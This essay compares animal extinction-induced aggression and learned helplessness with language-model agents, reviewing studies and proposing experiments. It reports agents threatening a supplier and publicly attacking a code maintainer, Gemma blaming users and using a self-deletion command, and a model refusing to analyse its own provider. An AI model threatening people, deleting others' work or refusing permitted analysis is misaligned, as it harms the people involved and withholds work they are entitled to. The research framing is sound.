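When food stops coming, a pigeon may attack another pigeon that had nothing to do with the loss. Language models sometimes turn hostile after failures too, but in the best-known cases they targeted the person or company that had got in their way. That looks more like a dispute than like the pigeons' behaviour. A fair comparison would need to test whether a model turns hostile towards a bystander after a failure.

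### The pigeon in the corner

In *Extinction-induced aggression* (1966), Azrin, Hutchinson and Hake alternated periods when pigeons earned food by pecking a key with periods of extinction, when pecking earned nothing. A second pigeon, restrained nearby, had no control over the food, but the first bird attacked it as soon as extinction began. Some birds also attacked a stuffed pigeon. According to *Avian Emotions*, the attackers pecked hard at the other bird's throat and head, especially around the eyes, and often pulled out feathers.

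Azrin had already found that rats attacked each other when they received electric shocks, and he wondered whether an unpleasant event that caused no physical pain would have the same effect. He and his colleagues tested several other explanations for the pigeons' attacks. Birds that had grown up alone attacked too, so they hadn't learned to do it by competing with other pigeons. The birds also attacked when the food had been free, so the attacks didn't require a previously successful response to stop working. Signaling the extinction period made no difference.

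The researchers found that another possible cause, food happening to return just after an attack and so rewarding it by accident, was not a factor.

The birds attacked for longer if they had received more food before it stopped, and less if they had eaten their fill beforehand. Seeing and hearing food arrive, without eating any, did not lead to attacks. Azrin and colleagues concluded that the change from food to no food was itself aversive and produced the aggression.

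The animals don't seem to attack to get the food back. Polson (1985), in *Schedule-Induced Aggression*, describes a later experiment in which food arrived only after an animal had gone 30 seconds without attacking. The animals still attacked, although this delayed their food.

Sakuma and Moriyama (2019), in *The interrelation between pigeons’ schedule-induced aggressive behavior and the recipients’ counter-behavior*, repeated much of the original procedure with a clear plastic shield to protect the second bird. Eight times per session, each of four hungry pigeons earned ten helpings of food and then went five minutes without any. Three pecked at the shield more in these sessions than in sessions with no food. The fourth, which turned out to have a health problem, hardly pecked at it in any session.

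The birds on the other side of the shield pecked at it even more, though they were not hungry and had lost nothing. In most pairs, the two birds' pecking rose and fell together. Some of the aggression may therefore have been a response to the other bird, not to the missing food. In the 1966 experiments, some target birds fought back so fiercely that the attackers stopped attacking.

### Do the attacks fade?

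Within a single extinction period, attacks are most common just after the last food and then decline. The evidence is mixed on whether they also decline over repeated periods. Polson notes that Azrin and colleagues found steady levels of attack across many periods, with some birds still attacking after more than three months. But in a 1966 study by Thompson and Bloom, fighting had fallen almost back to its original level by the fifth period.

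Animals also attack when rewards are infrequent but haven't stopped. If an animal has to make a fixed number of responses for each reward, it attacks mostly in the pause after a reward and early in the next run of responses. Attacks peak when each reward takes about 60 to 75 responses, and are less common when it takes many fewer or many more. It may be enough that the next reward is a long way off, as it often is for an agent that has just finished one long task and started another.

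Green and colleagues describe early studies in which monkeys and chimpanzees attacked people, objects or other animals after an experimenter withdrew a banana or replaced it with something worse. An attack on the person responsible therefore fits the animal findings, but we would also expect it from ordinary retaliation. An attack on a bystander is more informative because retaliation can't explain it.

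### Aggression in people

In a 1970 experiment summarised by Behaviorist Book Club, Kelly and Hake paid nine teenagers for pulling a lever and then stopped the payments. Seven of them punched a target more when the money stopped. If each teenager had been equally likely to punch more or less, at least seven would have punched more about 9% of the time. According to the summary, punching fell whenever the money came back, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

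Polson tried to produce a similar effect in students and measured how hard they pressed buttons and a lever. Single losses at roulette had no consistent effect. In a second experiment, students played a guessing game against a computer, and Polson secretly controlled who won. In the final version, students had a mixture of wins and losses before they began to lose every time. Seven of the eight then pressed harder on the first of the measured responses. Polson had adjusted the method several times to get the largest effect, so this result needs independent replication.

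It is also debatable whether pressing a button harder is aggression. Harder presses could count as an extinction burst, since force is one of the things researchers examine when looking for bursts.

The most cited clinical figure comes from the 1999 study of self-injury by Lerman, Iwata and Wallace. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* (Leaf, Cihon and colleagues, 2021) reports that 15 of the study's 30 participants showed extinction bursts or aggression. These side effects were less of a problem when therapists also rewarded other behaviour.

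The figure combines aggression with bursts, so it doesn't show that extinction made half of these people aggressive. Bursts alone appeared in 16 of the study's 41 data sets, so they could account for most of the 15 people. Later clinical work doesn't settle how often extinction causes aggression. For example, the 2024 figure from Muething and colleagues counts bursts, so it can't confirm a rate of aggression. The clinical evidence suggests that aggression is a risk of extinction, especially when extinction is the only treatment, but it gives no good estimate of how often it happens.

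### Insulting Gemma

Google's Gemma model shows distress when users keep rejecting its answers. Shah and Africa tested whether a harsher tone would raise its frustration score by replacing the neutral rejections with insults such as "Are you stupid?" The score levelled off earlier, and at a lower level, than it had with neutral rejections.

Shah and Africa suggest that insults gave Gemma someone to push back against, so it blamed the user instead of itself. In one reply, it wrote that the user's "continued negative input creates a conflict". This is their interpretation of the transcripts, and they don't report how often each kind of blame occurred. Insults aren't necessary for this, since Gemma also blamed the user under neutral rejection, sometimes accusing them of enjoying its failure.

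The frustration scale complicates the result further, because its description of a score of 5 included negative self-evaluation. If Gemma stopped calling itself useless and started calling the user cruel, its score could fall even though it had become more hostile. To find out whether insults make Gemma more aggressive, a researcher would need to score blame of the user separately from self-blame.

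Insults are also a poor match for extinction. Polson distinguishes aggression after something painful begins, such as a shock, from aggression after something pleasant ends, such as a supply of food, and insults fit the first type. Rats attack more strongly when the shock is stronger, so if Gemma worked the same way, it should become more hostile as the insults get worse. But people often answer back when insulted, and a model trained on millions of human arguments could do the same without anything like pain.

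### Threats to a supplier and an attack on a maintainer

Two cases involve agents that were doing a job. In 2025, Andon Labs reported that an agent managing a simulated vending-machine business in the Vending-Bench test sent a supplier a series of escalating threats. In February 2026, another agent published an attack on a maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code.

Neither setback was strictly a withdrawal of reward, because a deployed agent ordinarily receives no reward. The closest thing to extinction would be a long series of successful orders or accepted code that suddenly ended.

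The targets weren't bystanders. The supplier was the other party to the deal, and the maintainer had made the decision that the agent attacked.

The timing of the threats doesn't fit the animal pattern well either. Pigeons attack most at the start of extinction, but the threats to the supplier grew stronger. Treating each unsatisfactory reply from the supplier as a new disappointment doesn't explain the difference, because a pigeon that returns to the key and gets nothing is also disappointed again, yet its attacks decline. We can't tell from the published attack on the maintainer whether the agent's hostility was rising or falling.

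There are at least three simpler explanations. The first is that the agents were imitating people. Someone who is owed goods or money typically sends a reminder, then a final notice, then a threat of legal action, so a model that continues this kind of correspondence will escalate. People also complain in public about editors and officials who turn them down.

A second possibility is that the agents were still pursuing their goals. A threat may persuade a supplier to deliver or pay a refund, and public criticism may persuade a maintainer to reconsider. Training could encourage such methods if they sometimes worked, which would make them operant responses, unlike the attacks that delayed the animals' food.

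Finally, the operator's instructions may have encouraged hostility. An agent told to protect its profits by any means, or to stand up for its work, may treat making a threat or writing an angry article as part of its job. Researchers could test this by restarting the agent from just before the setback, many times with its original instructions and many times with neutral ones. If the hostility disappeared under the neutral instructions, failure alone could not explain it.

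Imitation and goal pursuit both explain the growing threats better than extinction does. All three explanations remain possible for the attack on the maintainer, and none of them requires the loss of an expected reward. Two cases are also too few to show how common such behaviour is, especially since people are more likely to publicise an agent that attacks a maintainer than one that accepts a rejection.

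### A test with a second agent

A fair test would put a second, uninvolved agent in the same environment. The first agent might do the file-conversion job from the test for bursts, in which the tool breaks after 30 files, while the second does unrelated work in a neighbouring folder. The first agent could message the second, delete its files or stop its program, but none of this would help to repair the tool or finish the conversion.

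The second agent should answer every message with the same neutral acknowledgement. Otherwise the two might provoke each other, as the pigeons on either side of the shield may have done. The researcher should also give the first agent a reliable record showing that the second one can't affect the tool. Without that record, stopping the second agent's program could be a sensible attempt to remove the cause of the fault. The two programs also shouldn't share memory or processing time, because then the first agent could benefit from shutting the other down.

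The main measure would be harmful actions, with insults counted separately, because an agent can write an angry message without doing anything else harmful, or delete a colleague's work while remaining polite. Raters should judge each action or message without knowing whether the tool was working, since a message may sound more hostile to someone who knows the agent has just failed.

The comparison runs would be the same except that the tool would either always work or never work. The researcher should also vary the number of successes before the failure. Pigeons attacked for longer after receiving more food, so an agent that resembled them would do more harm after 30 successful conversions than after five, and would do most of it soon after the tool broke.

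Harmful actions may be rare, so the experiment would need many runs. If 1% of runs included a harmful action, 300 runs would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Comparing the rates of harmful actions after 5 and after 30 successes would take many more runs.

The researcher could test for goal pursuit by penalizing harmful actions, for instance by delaying the conversion after each one. An agent trying to finish its job should then stop attacking, whereas the animals in the experiment Polson describes kept attacking even though attacking delayed their food.

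Imitation would be harder to rule out, because people also take out their frustration on bystanders. Even if the agent attacked at the right time and to its own disadvantage, it might be acting like an angry person in a story. The researcher could reduce this problem by training small models in a world of neutral symbols, where one move takes points from a second player and brings the model nothing. The models would first earn rewards with a different move, which would then stop earning them. If the models began to take the second player's points only after losing a reward, and comparison models that had never earned one didn't take them, human stories about anger would be a much less likely explanation.

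## Does uncontrollable failure make agents helpless?

Dogs that have received electric shocks they couldn't stop often fail to learn an easy escape the next day. Nobody seems to have shown this effect in a language-model agent. The closest experiment used two small models and found that control over rewards sped up later learning, while a lack of control did little harm. Within a single context, a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, but the model seems to be copying its mistakes rather than giving up.

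### The dogs that didn't jump

Baratta, Seligman and Maier recall in *From helplessness to controllability* (2023) that two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, discovered the effect by accident. Dogs they had given shocks paired with a tone later failed to learn to escape shocks in a different box.

Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock Upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, left out the tone. They strapped eight dogs into a hammock and gave each one 64 five-second shocks that it could not stop. A day later, they put each dog in a box where it could end a shock by jumping a shoulder-high barrier. Over ten trials each, these dogs failed to escape 68 times out of 80, and five never escaped. Eight dogs with no earlier shocks failed 16 times, and only one never escaped.

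The dogs did little better when the shocks in the box were stronger, so they hadn't simply got used to shocks. Overmier and Seligman also ruled out that the dogs had learned some way of tensing or moving in the hammock that later interfered with jumping. They paralysed another group with curare during the first shocks, so those dogs couldn't practise any movement, and they still failed 47 times. Dogs given curare but no shocks failed 13 times.

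None of these dogs could stop the first shocks, so *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (Seligman and Maier, 1967) used a yoked design to test whether control mattered. One group of dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. A yoked group received shocks of the same length, but pressing their panels did nothing. A third group received no shocks before the test in the box.

| Group | Average failures in 10 trials | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
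|---|---|---|
| Could stop the first shocks | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No earlier shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

Six dogs in the two shocked groups failed, and all six were in the yoked group. If control over the shocks made no difference, this would happen only about 0.35% of the time.

Seligman and Maier set the length of each shock for the yoked dogs to the average for the whole group that could press a panel to stop the shock, though later accounts often describe each yoked dog as paired with one partner. They also dropped two dogs that never learned to use the panel, which may have left better learners in that group. One of the two later learned to jump normally, but they tested it after 48 hours, when helplessness has usually worn off.

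The effect's duration is less clear than its size. When Overmier and Seligman waited 48 hours before the test, failures fell from 57 to 18 out of 80. But when Seligman and Maier retested their six failing dogs after a week, five of them failed every trial again. By then, these dogs had also failed to escape in the box itself, and that experience may have contributed to their later failures.

### Why helplessness is not a stage of extinction

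Helplessness differs from the giving up that ends extinction, after an animal has tried harder, tried other things and attacked a neighbour. The yoked dogs never lost a reward, and they never had a response that worked. A rat that stops pressing a lever once it no longer delivers food has learned something true about that lever. It would be helpless only if it then failed to learn about a different lever that did deliver food.

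Seligman and Maier define control by comparing two probabilities, where O is the outcome and A is an action:

P(O | A) and P(O | not A).

An animal has no control over an outcome if, for every action, the outcome is equally likely whether or not the animal takes that action. By this definition, a rat in extinction has no control over food, since the probability of food is zero either way. But the rat gets no food at all, whereas the yoked dogs' shocks kept starting and stopping regardless of what the dogs did. The equivalent with rewards would be food that arrives at random times. Baratta and colleagues recall that the original theory predicted that this would also interfere with later learning.

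An agent working on an impossible task is in much the same position as the rat, because its tests fail whatever it does. It would be more like the dogs if it found failure messages unpleasant, but nobody has established that it does.

In the closest human parallel, Hiroto and Seligman (1975) exposed people to noise they couldn't stop or problems they couldn't solve, and concluded that both experiences taught people that their actions made no difference. In *Causal inference and learned helplessness* (2026), people tried to influence a set of changing variables in real time. Those with little practical control became helpless regardless of how common rewards were or whether they correctly understood what caused what. A low success rate alone might therefore not make an agent helpless.

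### Control is what the animal learns

The dogs that could stop the shocks did about as well as dogs that had received none, so Seligman and Maier proposed that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did would help. But the same results would appear if shocks made any dog passive unless it could stop them.

In 2016, Maier and Seligman revised their theory and adopted the second explanation, that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock and animals learn that they have control. Baratta and colleagues review the evidence, which comes mostly from male rats. A long series of shocks strongly activates serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, which makes the rats passive and fearful. If a rat can stop the shocks by turning a wheel, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this control and quiets those cells. Activating the cells with a drug makes rats passive even without shocks,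 and blocking them during the shocks prevents the passivity.

The revised theory also explains why the effect fades: the cells stay oversensitive for about as long as the rats stay passive, typically two or three days. It is not obvious why a belief that nothing helps would disappear in that time. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (Tafet and Ortiz Alonso, 2025) also associates a sense of control with more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex and less in this brainstem region.

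Earlier experience of control can protect an animal from later helplessness. In a second experiment, Seligman and Maier let nine dogs learn to escape shocks by jumping the barrier before giving them inescapable shocks in the hammock. During the inescapable shocks, these dogs pressed the useless panels more than dogs without that experience, and they later escaped normally. Nine other dogs had their first shocks in the same box, but jumping didn't stop the shocks, and this didn't protect the dogs.

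Lieder, Goodman and Huys (2013), in *Learned helplessness and generalization*, treat helplessness as a problem of inference, in which an animal uses one situation to judge how much control it will have in others. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose an animal lives either in a world where it can control 80% of situations or in one where it can control 20%, and it gives the first a probability of 0.1. Its chance of controlling the next situation is

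0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%.

One uncontrollable experience lowers this to 22%, while one controllable experience raises it to 38%. An animal that expects little control therefore learns more from having control than from lacking it, as in the revised theory. If its estimate started at 50%, the two experiences would move it by equal amounts, to 32% or 68%.

A companion paper, *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning*, adds that careful thought is worth more when the animal expects its choice to matter. But a low expectation of control can't be the whole explanation, because the dogs that had never been shocked escaped without first learning that they had control.

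### Two copies of one model

Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, applied the yoked design to copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. When the design is used with two animals, each shock stops when one of them responds, so the timing suits that animal better than its partner. Copies of a model avoid this old problem because they start out identical.

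The copies played a text game in which they answered A or B on each of two turns. Schulz had already taught the starting model to answer B and then A. The copy with control earned a reward with probability 0.9 after that sequence and 0.1 after any other. The yoked copy got the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies received a penalty of 0.2 for answering B on the first turn, to represent the effort of pressing a panel.

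Each copy played 512 games while its weights changed. Across eight pairs, the copies with control gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 games, and the yoked copies gave it in 634. In 2,369 games, the yoked copies answered A twice, which avoided the cost. The yoked dogs changed in a similar way and usually stopped pressing their panels after about 30 shocks.

Schulz then cleared the prompt and reset the training program, so that each copy kept only its weights. Both twins learned a new game with the letters X and Y, once for each of the four possible answer sequences. The copies with control gained more than their yoked twins in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.02 points (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16), where a point is a hundredth of a unit of reward after costs. The difference reflects how fast the copies learned, since both kinds performed equally well after 16 updates.

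Practice on the rewarded sequence doesn't fully explain the advantage. When the new game required the same answer twice, the copies with control started slightly behind their twins. After four updates, their probability of giving the required sequence was higher than their twins' by about 10 percentage points for one repeated answer and 12 for the other.

The advantage also appeared in eight newly trained starting models (3.02 points) and in the larger Qwen3-1.7B (3.90 points). In the eight new starting models, the advantage was only 0.61 points when the target was the reverse of the rewarded sequence, and the interval included zero. All the copies had kept practising that reversed sequence in a side game, so they had less left to learn.

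### A benefit more than an injury

Schulz added reference copies to find out whether having control had helped one twin or lacking it had harmed the other. These copies trained only on the side game and did no learning from rewards. Copies with control gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies. Yoked copies gained 0.56 points more, with an interval from −0.22 to 1.50, so any harm from lacking control was probably very small.

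This differs from the result with dogs. Dogs with control did no better than dogs that received no shocks, and yoked dogs did much worse. Schulz's result agrees with the revised theory that control is what is learned, but the yoked copies never became helpless. The copies also received no shocks, so they had nothing equivalent to the stress that makes animals passive.

The comparison may miss some harm because the yoked copies still had some control. Their answers determined their penalties, which they learned to avoid. If that learning made them faster on the new game, it could have cancelled out damage from the meaningless rewards.

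The copies with control had also practised different answers from their twins. Schulz trained further copies to imitate the answers from the copies with control, but without the rewards. These gained 3.35 points over the reference copies, close to the 3.81 points for control. Much of the advantage in the first experiment could therefore come from the answers the copies practised.

A second experiment, with 16 pairs, removed this difference by fixing the answers in advance. Both twins trained on the same answers in the same order, with no costs. In every batch of eight games, two had the answer B then A, and each twin earned a reward in two games. One twin was rewarded in the two games with that answer, while Schulz chose the other twin's rewarded games without regard to the answers. On a new task with three steps and three options, the first twin's probability of a correct answer rose by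 8.67 percentage points more than the other's (95% interval 7.71 to 9.45), and the first twin did better in all 16 pairs.

The arithmetic of the update suggests a reason. The training rule compares each game's reward with the average of the other seven, so the advantage is 1 − 1/7 = 6/7 for a rewarded game and 0 − 2/7 = −2/7 for an unrewarded one. For the first twin, B then A gets +6/7 every time. For the second, the average advantage of any answer is

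2/8 × 6/7 + 6/8 × (−2/7) = 0.

One twin's weights therefore move in a consistent direction for 64 updates, while the other's updates largely cancel out. Schulz leaves open the possibility that any consistent training would have the same benefit, even if the rewards didn't depend on the answers.

This experiment compared only the twins, so it can't show whether having control helped one or lacking it harmed the other. The twin with control also began the new task 2.92 points ahead, which may have affected how quickly it improved.

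In the first experiment, Schulz could predict the advantage from the copies' weights before the new game began. A simplified mathematical model of each copy showed that the advantage came from how strongly a training step changed the answers, and that the starting answers contributed almost nothing. Two models with the same test scores could therefore need different amounts of further training.

### Why the button game says little about deployed agents

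The advantage Schulz found consists entirely of changes to the weights, which ordinarily stay fixed in a deployed agent. Even if uncontrollable rewards had damaged the yoked copies, an afternoon of failing tests couldn't damage a coding agent in the same way.

The copies also had no way to stop trying, whereas the helpless dogs lay still and took the shocks. A copy that needs a few more updates to learn a game hasn't given up on it. Schulz trained only part of each model's weights, on a game with four possible answers, and the larger model had 1.7 billion parameters. These results don't show whether a large agent with a choice of tools would give up sooner after a run of failures.

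Impossible tasks in training also poorly match the yoked copies' experience. Those copies kept earning rewards unrelated to their answers, while an agent that always fails earns none. Under group-relative training, an impossible task has no effect on the weights.

A grader that makes mistakes is a closer match. OpenAI, for example, found faulty tests in its coding benchmark. If a test rejects some correct programs, the reward depends less on what the agent wrote. Schulz suggests that a model trained with noisier grading would learn more slowly from later training, but nobody has yet tested this by training a real agent.

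### Errors in the context

An agent with fixed weights could still become helpless within a single context. In tests, Gemma wrote despairing text and used a self-deletion command. This resembles helplessness, but the tests didn't include a solvable task afterwards, so they don't establish whether it had become helpless. Other studies have measured whether a record of mistakes makes a model less accurate.

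Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to its own previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong. They then planted wrong answers in the model's earlier turns.

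The models were less accurate on turn 100 when more errors were planted in their earlier answers. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on that turn when all the earlier answers were correct, but they also got worse with more errors. The Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

This effect isn't helplessness, because the models got no feedback that their answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models were continuing a pattern, since the most likely continuation of a record full of wrong sums is another wrong sum. Reasoning may help because the models then work out each turn from scratch, and their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

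*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) describes a similar effect within single long answers. Editing the first part of an answer to contain more errors made the rest less accurate. The overall share of errors had roughly twice the effect of errors in the last ten items. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, even when the share of errors stayed the same, so a study of failure has to control for length.

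In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to that of an agent retrying a task. They showed models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check these, and asked for a new solution. Averaged over four sets of competition mathematics problems, one wrong solution lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51% to 18%, while GPT-5's fell only from 86% to 83%. Accuracy usually fell even when the prompt identified the earlier solution as wrong.

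Here even models that reason before answering were affected, unlike those in the running-total task. This may be because Cheng and colleagues told the models to examine wrong solutions to the same problem, whereas each sum could be done without looking at the old answers. Unlike helpless dogs, which stop trying, the models tried again, but in a puzzle where Cheng and colleagues could compare the structure of solutions, the new attempts resembled the wrong ones the models had just read.

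Models copying their own earlier replies may also contribute to despairing text. Soligo and colleagues found that a model's expressed frustration rose far less when they replaced its earlier replies with a note saying the replies had been omitted.

### "Learned incapacity"

Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, borrows from learned helplessness to describe a different behaviour, selective refusal. In one 86-turn conversation, a model readily analysed outside companies and institutions but repeatedly declined to analyse its own provider or the provider's policies, saying that the function wasn't available or that it would need internal documents. Lee calls this "learned incapacity" and suggests that training from human feedback can teach a model to withhold answers it could give.

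This kind of refusal doesn't result from uncontrollable failure. If training rewards a model for declining certain questions, the reward depends on what the model does, so the model has control in the sense used for the dogs. Refusing would then be an operant response to a particular subject. The model also kept working normally on other subjects, whereas the dogs' failure carried over from the hammock to a separate box.

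Lee makes no causal claim and presents the term as a description to guide further research. The study covers one conversation and has no comparison model, so it can't show how common the pattern is or that training produced it. The model may also have been right that it lacked the documents.

### Does failing one task spoil the next?

Testing an agent for helplessness means checking whether it does worse at a solvable task after failing at an impossible one. An experiment by Wang and colleagues seems to test this by disabling the first function an agent called. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 71.4% of questions under normal conditions and 41.1% when the first function it called failed, although another solution always remained.

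But the broken function also took away the solution that the agent had found first. In 53–66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the agent's searches. In only 6–14%, the agent tried the right function and gave up on using it properly. A researcher could measure the effect of the failure itself by removing the same function before the agent starts, so that the agent faces an equally hard problem without having failed.

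Switching tasks can also make a model perform worse, even without failure. *LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) found that a conversation about one task often makes a model worse at a different one, and its design did not depend on the model failing the first task. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) measures this drop by comparison with a conversation made up of examples from the new task. An agent that fails at programming and then does badly at booking a flight might have done just as badly after programming successfully.

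Some evidence suggests instead that past success helps agents. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at agents that had recovered from one error and then made another. They recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. This resembles how first learning to jump protected the dogs. But some types of error may be easy, and an agent could recover from two errors of such a type without learning anything from the first.

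The yoked design could answer this question. Two agents would each look after a simulated server that sends bursts of error messages. The first could stop each burst with the right command, while the second would see the same messages stop at the same moments whatever it did. A third agent would do other work successfully, producing about as much text. All three would then get an unrelated, solvable task in the same context and could stop at any time.

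Even if only the yoked agent gave up early, it might just be copying long stretches of waiting in its context. The researcher could address this as Schulz did, by writing the commands in advance, so that both contexts contain the same commands and the same number of errors. The errors would stop right after a particular command in one context and at unrelated times in the other. A difference on the new task would then show that the agent had picked up whether its actions had any effect.

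Giving up early might also be reasonable. If the new task ran on the same faulty server, the agent would have good reason to expect its commands to fail, as in the account by Lieder, Goodman and Huys. The new task therefore has to be unrelated, and the researcher should tell the agent that the server is no longer involved.

### Starting again with a fresh context

If a deployed agent became helpless in this way, a fresh context would completely cure the helplessness, as long as the software saved no notes and the environment was also reset. The dogs recovered after about two days, but waiting would not help an agent whose context stays the same.

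Removing earlier turns reduced the effect of past errors in the models that Sinha and colleagues tested without reasoning. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared models finishing a task at the end of a dialogue with models finishing it from a fresh start. Only the fresh start succeeded in 34 model-task pairs, and only the full dialogue succeeded in 5. This difference reflects the effect of conversation history in general, and past failures may account for little of it.

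Deleting failures can also backfire, as it did with Gumaan's small model, and it is even riskier when the agent's mistakes have changed its environment. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, edited the record, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The new model got 66% of the next few entries right with a truthful note about the error and the correct value, compared with 51% with an uninformative note. Rewriting the record to show the correct value being entered, while the grid still held the wrong one, lowered the share from 50% to 44%.

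Pakhomov and colleagues didn't test an empty record, so their results don't show how an agent would do with no history. But it would inherit a common problem. Of 1,074 runs in which agents had declared their work finished, 393 left the grid with a wrong value that the software had confirmed as entered. An agent starting afresh would have no record of how that value got there.

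## Do remedies that work with animals also work with agents?

Some remedies help both animals and agents, but mostly for different reasons. Behaviour analysts, who apply learning research to people's behaviour, soften extinction mainly by rewarding an alternative response, gradually making that reward scarcer, and signalling when no reward is available. The closest equivalents for language models have had mixed results. Retraining the model has worked much better against despairing text, and removing the failed command from the context has worked better against repetition.

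If a rat's behaviour and an agent's have the same cause, changing that cause should change both. But a remedy that works on both is weaker evidence that they share a cause, since rest helps with both a sprained ankle and a cold. To judge the analogy, we therefore need to know how a remedy works as well as whether it works.

### Rewarding something else

*Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* (Fisher, Greer and colleagues, 2018) describes a common treatment for self-injury and aggression called functional communication training. Therapists find out what the behaviour gets the child, such as a toy or an adult's attention. They then teach the child to ask for it, for example by handing over a picture card, and stop rewarding the destructive behaviour. In the 25 treatments Briggs and colleagues examined, this combination reduced destructive behaviour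 by 92% on average.

Alternative reward also seems to prevent extinction bursts. Behaviorist Book Club summarises a 2025 experiment in which rats stopped getting food for pressing a lever and got zero, one or six pellets from another source. Six pellets could prevent the burst, as Shahan's theory of competing activities predicts.

For a deployed agent, the nearest equivalent is an approved way to stop, such as the help-request tool that cut wasted effort in the study by Chen and colleagues. The tool worked without any reinforcement for using it.

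Soligo and colleagues tried to reassure Gemma by telling it at the start that it was naturally calm and didn't take criticism personally. They also told it with each rejection that finding a solution and proving the puzzle impossible were both wins. In three-turn conversations, the average frustration score fell from 4.3 to 2. But 10.5% of responses still scored 5 or more, and no model outside the Gemma and Gemini families had a share that high even without reassurance.

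The added line resembles an alternative reward because it presents another response as a success. But the user still rejected every answer, so that response was never rewarded. This is like telling a child that using the picture card was a good idea but never handing over the toy. The line also described the sort of character Gemma should play, and the two parts weren't tested separately. If the description of a calm character works just as well alone, the result isn't evidence about alternative reward.

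### What happens when the new reward becomes scarce

Parents can't hand over a toy every time a child asks, so therapists gradually make the reward for asking less frequent, which is known as thinning. Destructive behaviour temporarily returned during thinning in 76% of the treatments that Briggs and colleagues studied. At the steps where it returned, its highest rate rose from an average of 13% of its original level to 66%.

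The 76% depends partly on how many chances each treatment had to meet the rule. A treatment counted if the behaviour returned at any step, and treatments averaged about 4.4 steps. If ordinary variation gave each step a 37.5% chance of meeting the rule, as in the earlier calculation for bursts, about 88% of treatments would meet it at least once. The real chance rate is lower if many sessions had no destructive behaviour, because ties don't count. The average size of the increases is better evidence that scarcer reward mattered, although it includes only the steps where the behaviour went up.

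Fisher and colleagues explain the relapse with behavioural momentum, the theory described by Nevin and Grace. The old behaviour, as a share of its original rate, is

10^(−t(c + dr + pRₐ)/√(r + Rₐ)),

where t is the time since extinction began, r is the old reward rate and Rₐ is the alternative reward rate. The other letters set the strength of three effects: ending the old reward (c), the animal noticing the change (d) and competition from the alternative (p).

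The alternative reward appears in the numerator of this formula, where it suppresses the old behaviour, and in the denominator, where it makes that behaviour more durable. It adds durability because, according to the theory, any reward in a setting strengthens the behaviour that occurs there. When the alternative reward stops, the suppression ends but the added durability remains.

For illustration, suppose both reward rates are 60 an hour, t counts sessions, c is 1, d is 0.01 and p is 0.05. After five sessions of treatment, the old behaviour is down to 0.8% of its original rate. If the alternative reward then stops, the behaviour jumps to 13% in the sixth session. Had there never been an alternative reward, it would be at 6% in that session. The alternative reward therefore reduces the old behaviour more while it lasts, but stopping it causes a relapse to a higher rate than if it had never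 been given.

The theory suggests three precautions: rewarding the destructive behaviour less often before treatment, rewarding the request less often during treatment, and continuing treatment for longer. Together they reduced relapse in the four children that Fisher and colleagues treated. *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* (Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) later compared the precautions across 21 children. Rewarding the request less often helped only one of three children, and longer treatment helped four of six.

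Mitteer and colleagues divided each child's relapse by the child's rate of destructive behaviour before treatment. By this measure, sparser reward before treatment seemed to help all six children who received only that precaution, but when they compared the actual rates, it helped only three. One boy, Owen, showed destructive behaviour 11 times a minute with the precaution and 9.8 times without it, yet his relapse looked smaller with the precaution because it was divided by a higher earlier rate. Reporting an agent's retries as a share of their earlier level could mislead in the same way.

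No agent study seems to have tried thinning. A developer could first give an agent full credit in training for admitting that a task is impossible, then reduce that credit in steps.

### Signals that no reward is coming

In the treatments that Briggs and colleagues examined, therapists already signalled when asking would work and when it wouldn't. The old behaviour still returned, but there was no comparison without signals, so the signals may have helped.

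Losing the alternative reward can become a signal. Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues (2025), in *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence*, trained 49 rats to press a lever for food. That lever then permanently stopped working, and a second one began to deliver rewards. For one group, the second lever delivered rewards in every session. For the others, 30-minute sessions in which it delivered rewards alternated with sessions in which neither lever did.

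When both levers stopped delivering food, the rats whose second lever had always delivered it went back to pressing the first. Rats that had experienced 30-minute sessions without food showed no significant increase in pressing the first lever. Fifteen-minute sessions without food reduced the relapse, but five-minute sessions did not reliably do so. The rats that were better protected against relapse did not press the first lever more over the whole treatment. Shahan and colleagues attribute the result to the rats learning that the first lever still doesn't work when the second stops delivering food.

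An error message could give an agent similar information, but in Gumaan's tests of small models, error messages had little control over what the models did. Gumaan tried to make the message clearer by cutting it down to the name of the error or by adding a hint about the correct call. Neither change measurably affected the chance that a model would repeat the failed call. An instruction not to repeat failed calls didn't lower that chance either.

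The rats, by contrast, had spent several sessions learning what the missing food meant. The closest equivalent for language models is probably Shi and colleagues' training on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable problems. In both cases, the learner experiences two conditions and learns when a response is worth making.

### Encouraging Gemma

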